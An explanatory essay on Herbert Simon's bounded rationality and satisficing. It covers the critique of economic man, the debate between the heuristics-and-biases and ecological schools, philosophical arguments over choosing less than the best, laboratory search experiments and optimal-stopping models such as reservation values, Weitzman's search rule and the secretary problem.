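# Bounded Rationality and Satisficing in Skilled Decision-Makers

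## Bounded rationality and the question it raises about skilled people

Bounded rationality is sensible choice by an agent with limited information, time and computing power. The idea comes from Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American trained in political science who also worked in economics, psychology and computer science. Its best-known part is satisficing, which means searching through options and taking one that meets a standard, without trying to find the best. Psychologists call that standard an aspiration level, the lowest value the chooser will accept, either overall or on one attribute. Maximizing, also called optimizing, means choosing the available option with the highest value.

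It is unsurprising that beginners settle for adequate options, but experts do it too. A chess master who sees a move that forces checkmate plays it without looking for another, and loses nothing because either would win the game. But many highly skilled commanders, doctors and executives also stop at an adequate option when a better one would have been worth having. Would they do even better if they kept looking? There are at least three plausible answers, which are easier to follow with some knowledge of the theory Simon was arguing against.

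### Economic man

Economists call the perfectly rational chooser in their models economic man, or *homo economicus*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, John Stuart Mill first described him in 1844 as a self-interested agent seeking to maximize his own utility. William Jevons added a calculus of marginal utility in 1871, and Frank Knight later added perfect foresight and clearly defined risks.

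Suppose economic man is a street vendor who must choose each morning between selling ice cream and umbrellas. Ice cream earns 200 dollars on a dry day and 20 on a wet one, while umbrellas earn 40 on a dry day and 300 on a wet one. The chance of rain is 30 per cent. He multiplies each pay-off by its probability and adds the results, which gives 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 20 = 146 for ice cream and 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 300 = 118 for umbrellas, so he sells ice cream. In general, he chooses the alternative *a* with the greatest sum of P(*s*) × V(*s*) over all its possible outcomes *s*, where P is the probability of the outcome given that choice and V is its value to him. If he had no idea how likely rain was, he could use the max-min rule and pick the alternative whose worst outcome is least bad. He would then sell umbrellas, which earn 40 dollars at worst, compared with 20 for ice cream.

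The arithmetic is easy, but meeting the requirements for it is hard for the vendor. Simon listed these requirements in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* in 1955. The chooser must know every possible outcome in advance, be able to rank any outcome against any other, and, for the expected-value rule, have definite probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He allowed that the unconscious might calculate better than the conscious mind, but saw no reason to build a theory on that possibility.

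In its place he wanted a theory of choice that fits the information and computing capacity that people and other organisms have. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) listed the main ways in which real choosers fall short of omniscience, all of which can affect the vendor. He does not know all his alternatives, because finding goods to sell takes time. Events outside his control, such as a road closure, can surprise him. He may also be unable to calculate consequences even when he has the facts. With fifty possible goods, a month of trading and leftover stock that ties each day to the next, there are more than 10^50 plans to compare. Simon added that people often have no consistent scale for weighing unlike things, such as a job's salary against its climate. He treated these limits as constraints on the problem itself, just as an animal's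 top speed limits what it can do.

### Risk, ambiguity, uncertainty and intractability

How badly the model of economic man fits depends on the problem. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research, uses a classification that builds on the work of the statistician Leonard Savage. The rest of the subject is hard to follow without this classification.

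Under *risk*, the chooser knows all the options, all the outcomes and their probabilities, as in roulette. Under *ambiguity*, he knows all the outcomes but not their probabilities, as when he draws a sweet from a bag that he knows holds only red and green ones, in unknown proportions. Under *uncertainty*, he cannot list all the outcomes. Savage's example was planning a picnic, where things can happen that no one could have named beforehand, and he thought that expected utility theory should not be applied there. Economists often use "ambiguity" and "uncertainty" interchangeably, which is unfortunate, because max-min reasoning requires a full list of outcomes and so can be applied to the bag of sweets but not to the picnic.

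A problem can also be *intractable*, meaning that it is well defined but too large to solve. Chess involves no chance or hidden information, and its rules fit on a page. Yet Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that about 10^120 games are possible. A machine that examined a billion billion games every second would need 10^102 seconds to examine them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Scheduling a workforce or planning a route with many stops can be intractable for the same reason.

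Intractability rules out proving that a move is best, but more computing can still produce better moves. Chess programs now beat every human player without having solved the game. Faster machines help less with uncertainty, because they cannot list what nobody can foresee. Artinger and colleagues tend to treat uncertainty and intractability together, as the settings where satisficing can do well, and contrast both with risk, where optimizing sets the benchmark. That grouping is reasonable for describing people, but asking what happens as computers improve requires separating the two.

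### How the idea developed

Simon's starting point was a 1934–35 study of public recreation in Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department managed jointly. The two heads seemed to agree on the programme's aims and did not seem to be fighting for territory, yet they kept disagreeing over how to split money between physical maintenance and play supervision. According to the economics Simon had read, they should have shifted money from one to the other until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. He concluded that they did not do this because they couldn't, as no one had any measure of what a dollar of either produced. The public works head also thought of a playground as a patch of green in a crowded city, while the recreation head thought of it as a place where children play together with adult guidance.

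This became the theme of *Administrative Behavior* (1947), a book on how organizations decide. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933-1947)*, traces the concept of satisficing to this book. Simon later said that the book mostly treated bounded rationality as a leftover category for whatever falls short of omniscience. The 1955 paper supplied a positive model, with search and an aspiration level, and a companion paper of 1956 introduced the word "satisficing". Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, point out that the phrase "bounded rationality" is absent from the 1955 paper and first appears in 1957.

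Economists were slow to take this up. Artinger and colleagues found only 35 citations of the 1955 paper up to 1969 in the Web of Science database, while Giarlotta and Petralia counted 23,991 on Google Scholar by September 2023. Google Scholar counts far more citations than Web of Science, so the true growth is smaller than these figures suggest. Simon won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 1978. In its announcement, *Studies of Decision-Making Lead to Prize in Economics* (1978), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences singled out his rejection of the omniscient, profit-maximizing entrepreneur in favour of cooperating decision-makers who must be content with a satisfactory alternative.

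Part of the resistance came from Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic if its predictions are good enough. On this view, people need only behave *as if* they maximized. Simon spent much of his Nobel lecture on this argument. He observed that many other decision rules would also produce the standard evidence for maximizing, such as the fact that people generally buy less of a thing when its price rises. He could cite Gary Becker, no critic of the classical theory, who had shown in 1962 that falling demand follows largely from the change in what people can afford, even if they choose irrationally. Market totals therefore cannot show whether individuals maximize or satisfice, and finding out requires watching them decide.

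### Two readings of "bounded"

Psychologists who observed how people make decisions split into two schools over what they saw. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began the heuristics-and-biases school in the 1970s. They studied where heuristics, simple decision rules that use only part of the available information, go wrong. Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, described the project as mapping the systematic biases that separate people's actual beliefs and choices from the optimal ones of the rational-agent model. This work therefore still uses economic man as its standard of comparison.

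One of their problems concerns a taxi in a hit-and-run accident. In the city, 85 per cent of cabs are Green and 15 per cent are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show he identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time. Of every hundred cabs, he would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue ones Blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Green ones Blue. The chance that the cab was Blue is therefore 12 in 29, or about 41 per cent. The typical answer was 80 per cent, which ignores how rare Blue cabs are.

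The ecological school, led by Gerd Gigerenzer, judges a rule by its results in the environment where people use it, and calls a good fit between the two ecological rationality. It treats a bound as a fact about the situation, for which a rule that ignores information may be the right tool. Artinger and colleagues, including Gigerenzer, write that Simon studied situations in which the conditions of the classical theory do not hold, whereas Kahneman and Tversky assumed that they do and read departures from the theory as lapses of rationality. They quote Simon's remark that "Bounded rationality is not irrationality."

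This is one side's account, and Kahneman and Tversky maintained that the disagreement was a matter of terminology. They were right to the extent that the two schools often look at different problems. The taxi puzzle supplies every number needed, so it is a problem of risk and has a right answer. (Some critics deny even this, because the puzzle leaves out how the witness reaches his judgement.) Planning a picnic has no such answer. Kahneman also accepted that intuition can be good, and gave the examples of a chess master who walks past a board and announces mate in three, and an experienced nurse who notices subtle signs of coming heart failure. But the two schools still disagree about whether an observer should, by default, suspect a mistake or a well-chosen tool when a skilled person uses a short cut and no one can compute the best choice.

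### Why a skilled person might stop

Artinger and colleagues report that virtually all dealers in a study of the online used-car market priced cars the same way. They began high, held the price for a fixed period, cut it by a set margin and repeated this until the car sold. A dealer who does this sells to the first buyer who meets the current price, without trying to work out which price on which day would earn the most. A standard economic model of maximizing sellers fits the market's average price and spread of prices well, as one would expect from Simon's argument about market totals, but the dealers' own rule is what predicts how the price of a particular car moves over time. Why would experienced traders with money at stake price this way?

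On the *limits explanation*, the dealer uses the rule because he cannot do better, and his decisions are worse as a result. Simon wrote in 1957 of people who satisfice because they "have not the wits to maximize". On this view, a dealer who could forecast demand for each car would earn more than one who follows the rule.

On the *cost explanation*, stopping early is the best use of scarce time, information and thought. A car ties up money every week it sits on the forecourt, and an afternoon spent analysing one hatchback leaves less time for the rest of the stock. In 1961 the economist George Stigler made this the standard treatment of search, in which a person keeps looking until the expected gain from looking further no longer covers the cost. On this view the dealer is a maximizer once his own effort counts as a cost. Simon had already worked out a version of the idea for a person selling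 a house, but saw that setting the ideal acceptance price requires virtually complete information about the probabilities of all future offers, which an ordinary seller lacks. He later conceded that standards which rise and fall with experience might end up close to the optimum in the long run.

The *environment explanation* holds that in some settings a simple rule with early stopping gives better results than fuller analysis would, even if the analysis were free. This seems to conflict with Good's principle, named after the statistician I. J. Good, which holds that free information can never be expected to harm a decision-maker, who can always look at it and choose as before. But the proof assumes an ideal reasoner with well-defined probabilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the principle fails in strategic situations, including markets where one side knows more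 than the other, and in some cases of uncertainty. Extra analysis can also hurt when data are scarce. With few past sales to learn from, an elaborate pricing model can mistake chance variation for a pattern, an error a cruder rule avoids by ignoring that variation.

These dealers all look alike from the outside, but their behavior should differ as time, data and computing power grow. If the limits explanation is right, early stopping should disappear once people or their machines can find the best option. If the cost explanation is right, standards should rise steadily as searching and thinking take less time, effort or money, though the dealer will still stop short of the best option as long as searching takes any of these. If the environment explanation is right, simple rules should keep performing better wherever uncertainty remains. In that case, faster computers alone should change little.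 More data may overturn the simple rule, but only if the future resembles the past closely enough for the data to turn an uncertain problem into something like risk.

The limits and cost explanations are harder to separate, since on either one better tools should lead to more thorough choices. In his Nobel lecture, Simon reported "some agreement" that average inventories had fallen significantly as American firms adopted formal methods for calculating when and how much to reorder. Managers could have done without these calculations earlier because they were unable to do them or because the calculations were not worth doing. The example is little evidence against the environment explanation, because demand for a stocked product is often regular enough to treat as risk.

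## What satisficing is and what it is not

The limits, cost and environment explanations all try to explain why people stop searching before they have seen every option. Writers have also used "satisficing" to mean having a goal that a person can fully meet, or knowingly taking the worse of two options. A commander might do any of these three things, each for different reasons. This section therefore begins with what Simon proposed.

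### Simon's procedure

The main example in Simon's 1955 paper is a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The procedure has four steps.

1. Set an aspiration level, here $15,000.
2. Search for options, here by waiting for offers.
3. Take the first option that reaches the level.
4. If nothing reaches it within a reasonable time, lower the level and go on searching.

The chooser's standard can also rise if good options prove easy to find. If they prove hard to find, he can lower it or look for kinds of option he had not considered. Simon once gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, at odds nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the options he allowed and tried to invent safer ones. He suggested that more persistent choosers widen their search more and lower their standards less.

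Simon made the procedure precise by replacing the usual scale of values with one that has only two. V(*s*) is 1 if the outcome *s* is satisfactory and 0 if not. The chooser then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all have the value 1. *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a collection edited by the philosopher Michael Byron, opens with a man at a racetrack who can bet $10 on either of two horses or keep his money. If he is content to go home with the money he brought, not betting guarantees that outcome, so he can ignore the odds. A maximizer would have to estimate each horse's chance of winning.

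This simple rule has drawbacks. A man who is content to break even will turn down a bet that is heavily in his favour because he might lose. If he will be content only with going home $50 richer, no action guarantees that, so he cannot choose until he lowers his target. Satisficing can also take probabilities into account. In a 1953 draft of the paper, Simon also considered a rule of accepting any option whose expected value reaches a fixed figure.

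Satisficing can save a great deal of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can be played in about 10^24 ways. When he looked only for a line of play that leads to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in the two positions he tested. The method works only if the player can recognize enough of the winning positions. A beginner using the same rule would save much less, because he would have to play many winning positions out to the end before he knew they were good enough.

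### Separate levels for separate things

Many choices involve attributes that are hard to compare, such as a job's salary and its climate. Simon proposed setting a minimum level for each attribute. An option is satisfactory when Vᵢ is at least kᵢ for every attribute *i*, where Vᵢ is the option's value on that attribute and kᵢ is the minimum level. Someone who wants at least $60,000 and at least 200 dry days a year can check any job against these two figures without deciding what a dry day is worth in dollars.

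The drawback is that a strength in one attribute cannot make up for a weakness in another. This person would reject a job in perfect weather at $59,900 and accept one that barely meets both minimums. If he would regret that choice, he has some idea of how much salary he would trade for better weather, and the rule doesn't use it.

Simon used the same device for groups, where the decision must meet each member's minimum, and for risky choices, where the worst possible outcome must still be acceptable. In market research, *A Satisficing Choice Model* describes shoppers who require a product to be acceptable on every attribute, so their choices depend on the order in which they look at the products.

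### A seller with two offers

Simon himself raised the objection that prices of $16,000 and $25,000 would both be satisfactory, yet any sensible seller would rather have $25,000. He gave two answers. Offers may come one at a time, so that the seller must reply to each before seeing the next. Alternatively, extra money may matter so much less beyond a certain point that classing prices only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory is a fair approximation of what the seller wants. These answers describe different sellers, because if satisfactory offers of $15,000 and $16,000 arrived on the same morning, the first would take the $16,000 and the second would care little which he took.

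Suppose satisficing is only a rule for ending the search. Both offers reach the seller's level, so he stops waiting for buyers. He still has to pick one, and he has no reason to pick the lower. In the appendix to his 1955 paper, Simon assumed that a seller who receives several good offers on one day accepts the highest. This seller would end up with $15,000 only if he opened that letter first and sold the house without opening the other.

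Simon wrote in a letter to Gigerenzer that he had used "satisficing" for choosing either "good enough" or "best-so-far" alternatives in order to end a search. Gigerenzer (2004) printed the letter after Simon's death in *Striking a Blow for Sanity in Theories of Rationality*. The best so far on the morning in question is $16,000. Artinger and colleagues claim that Simon thought "best so far" summarized his idea better, but he states no preference in the letter. He also told Gigerenzer that he had never regarded satisficing as a precisely defined technical term, which helps explain why later writers have used it in different ways.

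Now suppose instead that the seller has a satiable goal, meaning one he can fully meet, so that more of the same adds no value. He needs $15,000 to clear a debt and has no use for anything beyond it. The two offers are then equally good, and he can toss a coin. He is maximizing rather than settling for less, because his scale has only two values, goal met and goal not met, and either offer meets the goal. A chess master who can force checkmate in two ways is in the same position.

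Such a goal makes a visible difference when outcomes are risky. Artinger and colleagues describe a 1968 model by the economist Karl Borch in which a decision-maker wants only to avoid bankruptcy and so chooses whatever makes it least likely. A seller of this kind would prefer a certain $15,000 to a 99 per cent chance of $100,000. Few people care so little about gains beyond what they need to avoid bankruptcy, and Artinger and colleagues call the assumption somewhat counterintuitive. A later model, by Diecidue and van de Ven, starts with an option's ordinary expected utility, adds a bonus in proportion to the chance of reaching the aspiration level, and subtracts a penalty in proportion to the chance of missing it. Both of the seller's offers are certain to reach the level, so they earn the same bonus, and he takes the $16,000 because its ordinary utility is higher.

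The seller might also take the $15,000 while agreeing that $16,000 would be better for him. This is often what people mean when they say someone "settled". But his search is over and he could use the extra money, so neither a stopping rule nor a satiable goal explains his choice. The three explanations of early stopping do not explain it either, because they apply to a doctor who prescribes the first effective treatment she thinks of without looking for a better one, not to a doctor who has already thought of a better one.

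### Can it be rational to choose less than the best?

In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Slote argued in his Tanner lecture *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* that a rational person may seek less than the best for herself, both at a given moment and over a lifetime, and may sometimes reject what is better for her. He admitted that this would at first seem bizarre given philosophical tradition. His best-known example is an office worker who has had a good lunch and, in the middle of the afternoon, has free snacks within reach. She would enjoy one, and she is not on a diet, worried about spoiling her dinner or too busy to eat. She declines because she is fine as she is, and Slote sees nothing irrational in that. In a 1989 book he accepted that such a person always has a reason to take what is best for her, but held that her not needing it can count against that reason.

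Pettit and Slote (1984) took opposite sides in *Satisficing consequentialism*. Pettit allowed that people may have good, though not conclusive, reasons to adopt a policy of settling for enough, but held that the policy is irrational without such a reason. For example, if a friend asks the house seller why he took $15,000, he can answer that it was enough. But that answer doesn't explain why he took it instead of $16,000, because $16,000 was enough too.

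David Schmidtz distinguishes choosing among available options from deciding whether to keep looking for more. He finds satisficing much easier to defend while a person is still looking, since each week spent trying to sell a house, for example, is a week taken from the person's other goals. Byron argues that this kind of satisficing is really a way of maximizing, because the person accepts less in one part of life to do better overall. Metapsychology's review of *Satisficing and Maximizing* gives the example of Kate, who has eaten a good meal and dessert and turns down a friend's chocolates because she has had enough. She passes up some enjoyment, but may do so for something she values more.

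These critics therefore reject much less than they may seem to. C. Tucker, a philosopher who reviewed the debate, finds that Pettit, Schmidtz and Byron agree that people who do not know all their options may choose the best one they know of, if it is good enough. This is Simon's stopping rule, with the added step of choosing the best option found.

The remaining disagreement depends on what "best" means. *We Are Optimizers*, a paper written against Slote and his allies, argues that anyone who finds some special value in the lesser option makes it the best option in that respect. This is right if "best" takes in every reason a person has, and the office worker who prizes moderation is then choosing what is best by her own standards. If "best" means only what is best for her own well-being, Slote is right, but his claim is fairly mild, since people often give up some well-being for the sake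 of other things. It isn't sensible on either reading to take $15,000 over $16,000 for no reason.

In a stranger case, no best option exists. If a genie will grant a person any number of happy years they name, every number is worse than the next one up. Slote and Schmidtz think a person can rationally name some very large number, while the philosopher Roy Sorensen holds that every choice is irrational. Slote and Schmidtz seem right, since refusing to name any number would be worse than naming a large one. This reasoning does not apply to the house seller, who has a best offer in front of him.

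Slote's office worker is also easy to sympathize with because she alone bears the loss. Commanders, doctors and executives mostly choose on behalf of other people. A doctor who has two drugs of equal price and side effects, and prescribes the less effective one because it is good enough, is not showing moderation. Some moral philosophers defend doing less than the best for others, usually because the best would demand too much of the person doing it. *When Enough Is Not Enough*, for example, proposes that the good an act does should be sufficiently high in proportion to the burden on whoever performs it. This does not excuse the doctor, because prescribing the better drug is no more of a burden. When a skilled person passes over an option he knows to be better, he has probably made a mistake or has an unstated aim.

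### Telling a satisficer from a maximizer who counts the cost

A seller who takes the first good offer may be a satisficer. He may also be a maximizer who accounts for search costs, since the best policy given what he knows about offers and costs is often a threshold as well. Simon recognized this similarity, writing that if pay-offs and the cost of finding options were measurable on one scale, it would make sense to speak of an optimal degree of persistence. He objected that people generally do not know these costs. But an observer cannot see whether a seller has calculated his threshold or simply adopted it.

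Records of what people finally choose do not show whether they satisficed or maximized, as the economist Mark Dean explained in lecture slides for Columbia University. A shopper who always looks along the shelf in the same order and takes the first good-enough jam will choose exactly as a maximizer would who ranked the good-enough jams above the rest, in shelf order. If the shopper's search order can change between visits, any set of purchases is consistent with satisficing, because every jam could have been good enough and he could have bought the first one he saw.

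Watching the search itself is more useful. Dean (2017) lists two predictions in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*. A satisficer who has not looked at every option should choose the last one he looked at. And the better the best option he has seen, the less likely he should be to keep searching. Both predictions should also hold for many maximizers who account for search costs. To tell the two apart, an observer has to change the conditions and see whether the threshold for stopping moves as a calculation of those costs would require.

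### A test in the laboratory

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) gave 22 New York University undergraduates lists of 10, 20 or 40 sums of money and let them keep the one they picked in two randomly chosen rounds. Each amount was written out in words as arithmetic, with either three or seven additions and subtractions. The students had no time limit, but they missed the best amount almost 38 per cent of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 a round, or 17 per cent of what they could have had.

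To observe the search process, the experimenters ran a second version with 76 students. The computer recorded each student's selection at a random, undisclosed moment within two minutes, and only that selection counted. Students therefore had a reason to keep the best amount found so far selected. If they were working through the list one amount at a time and remembering the best, each new selection should have been worth more than the last. For almost 70 per cent of them, more than nine in ten switches fitted this pattern. Caplin and colleagues kept the 68 students whose record was clearly better than random clicking would produce.

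They then estimated, for each kind of list, the dollar value at which these students stopped. A single fixed level correctly described about 86 per cent of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were short and about 78 per cent when they were long, compared with 50 per cent for arbitrary stopping. Because they estimated one level for all students facing the same kind of list, allowing only for random variation, the result does not show differences between individuals.

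Two other accounts fitted worse. If students had searched for a fixed time, those who found a good amount at once would have carried on looking, but they stopped quickly. If they had worked out every sum and made mistakes, they would often have switched to a smaller amount, which they rarely did. The errors needed to explain their choices were also implausibly large. Even with errors that large, students would be expected to miss the best of 40 long sums 44 per cent of the time, but those in the second version missed it 81 per cent of the time.

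So the students had thresholds, but were these the thresholds people would set if they weighed the effort involved? Students in the untimed version also clicked on amounts as they went along, so Caplin and colleagues could estimate their thresholds too.

| Amounts in the list | Short sums: missed the best | Short sums: stopped at | Long sums: missed the best | Long sums: stopped at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
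| 10 | 7% | $10.05 | 24% | $8.41 |
| 20 | 22% | $11.73 | 56% | $8.39 |
| 40 | 29% | $16.38 | 65% | $10.39 |

The levels are lower for long sums, as they should be for someone who weighs effort against expected gain. But they are higher for lists of 40 than for lists of 10, and the optimal level does not depend on the length of the list, because one more sum takes the same effort and has the same chance of being a large amount however many others remain. The prizes averaged about $4, and large ones were rare. A student holding $10.05, the level for short sums in lists of 10, would gain about 32 cents on average by working out one more amount. At $16.38, the level for short sums in lists of 40, the average gain would be only 6 or 7 cents. A maximizer who weighs effort against gain could have both levels only if the same short sum felt about five times more tiresome in a list of 10 than in a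 list of 40.

In the version with the random moment, a new selection became less likely to count the longer a student went on, so a maximizer should have lowered his level as the seconds passed. Caplin and colleagues found little sign of this. A falling level conflicted with 32 per cent of the relevant observations, compared with 24 per cent for a fixed level.

They suggest that the students may have searched too much in long lists, or may have brought a habit from outside. A shopper who does not know how good a market's products are can learn by looking at more of them, and a large selection gives him more to learn from. The students had already seen a graph of the prizes, so they had nothing to learn, but they may have searched as usual. Such a habit is closer to Simon's idea of a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings than to an exact calculation, although the students did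 respond to effort.

Other evidence also points to a mixture of optimal search and satisficing. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked the eye movements of people choosing quickly among different numbers of items. Participants were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, and their rule for when to stop searching combined features of both.

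None of these people were experts at the task. The New York students each played about 30 rounds in an hour and showed no sign of improving, but they had little to learn because they knew the range of prizes from the start. A used-car dealer or a surgeon has had years to learn the drawbacks of waiting and how often something better turns up, so experienced people's thresholds may be much closer to optimal.

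## Stopping early when search is costly

An economist can calculate the optimal threshold for stopping if the searcher knows what offers to expect and what each one costs to obtain. This calculation makes the cost explanation exact.

### The best threshold for a seller

Suppose the house seller expects offers spread evenly between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for each new one costs him $200 in upkeep and lost time. If we rescale the offers so that the lowest possible is 0 and the highest is 1, the cost of waiting, *c*, is 0.02. He holds an offer worth *r* on this scale and is deciding whether to wait for another.

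The next offer has a chance of 1 − *r* of beating the one he holds. If it does, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between *r* and 1, so it will be better by (1 − *r*)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain from one more offer, (1 − *r*)²/2. He should wait if this exceeds *c* and sell if it doesn't. The reservation value is the offer at which the gain and the cost are equal:

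(1 − *r*)² / 2 = *c*, so *r* = 1 − √(2*c*)

When *c* is 0.02, *r* is 0.8, or $18,000. One offer in five is at least that high, so he will see five offers on average before he sells. If waiting costs less, he should hold out for more.

| Cost of one more offer | Reservation value | Offers seen, on average | Total spent on waiting, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 ($200) | 0.8 ($18,000) | 5 | $1,000 |
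| 0.005 ($50) | 0.9 ($19,000) | 10 | $500 |
| 0.0002 ($2) | 0.98 ($19,800) | 50 | $100 |

As waiting gets cheaper, the seller's standard rises towards the maximum of $20,000, but reaches it only if waiting is free. The cost of waiting has to fall to a quarter to halve the gap between his standard and the maximum. He sees more offers but spends less on waiting in total.

The threshold stays the same however long he has waited, provided that offers keep coming. He can't recover the money he has already spent, and the next offer is as likely to be good as the last one was. It also doesn't matter how low the rejected offers are. If every offer below $18,000 became an offer of $10,000, he would still hold out for $18,000 and do just as well on average, because he would have refused those offers anyway.

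A small error in the threshold costs little. If each offer costs $200 to wait for, a seller who follows the best policy ends up with $18,000 on average after waiting costs, and one who accepts the first offer of at least $17,500 ends up with $17,950. With the $15,000 threshold of Simon's seller, the average would be $17,100. Setting the threshold too high can be much worse. A seller who insists on at least $19,800 will wait for 50 offers on average, spend $10,000 and end up with $9,900, which is less than the lowest possible offer.

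In Stigler's 1961 version of the problem, the buyer decides in advance how many sellers to ask. If the house seller had to choose a number of offers in advance, he would choose six and end up with about $17,370 on average. Being able to stop whenever a good offer arrives is worth another $630 to him.

### Options that differ from one another

The seller has no reason to prefer one unseen offer to another. Research projects differ in cost, risk and promise, so a company choosing between them must decide which one to try first as well as when to stop.

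Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, pictured the searcher as Pandora facing a row of closed boxes. She knows what each box costs to open and how likely each possible prize inside it is. She can open as many as she likes, but she keeps only the best prize. Weitzman proved that she can find the best plan without comparing every possible one, which becomes impractical as the number of boxes grows. She gives each box a reservation value *z*, the size of a sure prize that would make her indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box with that prize to fall back on. If the prizes arrive without delay, *z* is the value at which the expected gain over *z* equals the cost of opening, as it was for the seller. She opens the boxes in descending order of *z* and stops once she holds a prize that beats the *z* of every box still closed.

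Under this rule, the best option to try first can be one that looks worse on its own. In Weitzman's example, a company wants a cheaper way of making a product and has two possible technologies. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and will save either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20 per cent chance of saving 240 and an 80 per cent chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10 per cent a period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Alpha is also cheaper, quicker and less risky, but the company should develop omega first because its reservation value is about 58, compared with about 56 for alpha. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 overall, while starting with alpha is worth 55.9. If omega succeeds, the company can stop and save the cost of alpha, which is still available if omega fails.

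An executive who begins with a long shot, or who lowers his standard as he searches, may still be maximizing. Weitzman pointed out that the acceptance level falls during an optimal search because the searcher tries the best prospects first and has only poorer ones left. Simon's satisficer also lowers his standard when good options prove hard to find, so an observer cannot tell from a falling standard whether the executive is maximizing or satisficing.

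Weitzman's rule depends on several assumptions, which he acknowledged. If the company could afford to develop only one technology, it should choose alpha. If Pandora can learn about the other boxes from the result of one, the best plan may be very complicated. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) let the searcher take a box without opening it, as an employer might hire someone without an interview, and found that this can change both the order of search and the stopping point.

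Simon objected to the assumption that an ordinary seller knows the probabilities of future offers. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that reservation values remain optimal for a large class of learning rules when the searcher learns about the options during the search. This answers Simon's objection to the form of the policy, but not his doubt that people could do the calculations.

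### When a rejected option is gone

The house seller can refuse an offer because another as good will come along sooner or later, but an employer with a limited number of applicants cannot count on that. Statisticians study an extreme version of her position called the *secretary problem*, in which she sees a known number of applicants in random order and must accept or reject each on the spot. She can tell only how an applicant ranks against those she has already seen, and she wants the best of them all.

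Her best plan is to reject the first 37 per cent of applicants and then hire the first one who is better than all of them. Artinger and colleagues attribute the proof to a 1966 paper by Gilbert and Mosteller. Suppose there are 100 applicants and she rejects the first *k*. If the best applicant is in a later place *i*, she will hire him only if the best of the *i* − 1 people before him was among the first *k*, because otherwise she would already have hired someone else. The probability that she hires him is therefore *k*/(*i* − 1). Averaging over all the places in which the best applicant might be gives her chance of success, which is highest, at about 37 per cent, when *k* is 37. As the number of applicants grows, both the share she should reject and her chance of success approach 1/*e*, or about 0.368.

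She interviews 74 of the 100 on average, even though interviews cost her nothing in this problem. She stops because going on would mean losing the person in front of her. Cheaper search raised the seller's standard, but it would not raise hers. Only more time to decide, or a way to go back to applicants she had rejected, would do that.

Her aim is also unusual, because she counts the second-best applicant as no better than the worst. About 37 per cent of the time, the best applicant is among those she rejects at the start, and she must then take whoever comes last. Most employers would rather have a good chance of hiring someone very good. Artinger and colleagues report that Todd and Miller (1999) found that other aims, including the highest expected quality, call for a shorter search. For example, if quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, an employer who rejects the first 37 of 100 applicants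 hires someone with an average quality of about 0.80. Rejecting only the first nine raises the average to about 0.905, but lowers her chance of hiring the best applicant from 37 to 22 per cent.

Todd and Miller suggested that this may be why people in experiments stop sooner than they should if they want the best option. The explanation is plausible for people who bring their everyday aims into the laboratory, but less convincing when the experimenter pays them only for finding the best, since stopping sooner then costs them money.

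### Thinking as a kind of search

A person who has all the facts may still have to search for a good answer by thinking. A chess player whose clock is running uses up time on every line of play she examines, much as the seller does on every offer he waits for.

In his 1996 survey *Why Bounded Rationality?*, Conlisk uses *P* for the problem of choosing the best action. If thinking is costly, the person also faces a second problem, *F*(*P*), which is to choose how much to think about *P*. She should think for the time *T* that maximizes the expected value of the resulting decision minus the cost of *T*. William Baumol and Richard Quandt called the solution an "optimally imperfect decision" in 1964.

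Suppose a manager is planning deliveries for the coming year. If she thinks for one hour, her plan will cost $900 more than the best possible plan. Two hours would reduce the excess to $450, three to $300 and four to $225. If her time is worth $100 an hour, she should stop after three hours, because the fourth would save only $75. If it is worth $25 an hour, she should stop after six. Either way, she should stop even though she could still improve the plan.

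Computer scientists have applied the same idea to machines. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian argued for a standard called *bounded optimality*. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better in that machine's environment. Suppose a letter-sorting machine receives one letter a second. One program reads 99 per cent of addresses correctly but takes two seconds over each, so half the letters go past unread. Another reads 95 per cent correctly in one second. The second program is better for that machine, despite its higher error rate, because it reads every letter.

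In psychology, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed a similar approach, *resource-rational analysis*. Researchers describe the problem a person faces, assume which mental operations she can perform and how much time and effort they take, and work out the best procedure that uses only those operations. They then compare this procedure with what people do and revise the assumptions if the two don't match. Lieder and Griffiths have used this approach to argue that anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number that comes to mind, may be a sensible way to use limited time. Each adjustment to an estimate improves it less than the one before but still takes time, so a person should stop before she reaches the best estimate.

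On this approach, the limits explanation and the cost explanation can both be partly true of the same person. A doctor may be unable to weigh forty possible diagnoses in ten minutes, and may also be making the best use of that time. Whether she could do better with the same brain in the same time remains in dispute.

### Looking one step ahead

Calculating the best amount of thought to give a problem can be harder than solving it. A simpler approach is to ask, before each step, whether that step would be worth taking if it were the last. This rule is optimal for the house seller, but it can lead Pandora to open the wrong box because it leaves out the option of opening another one afterwards.

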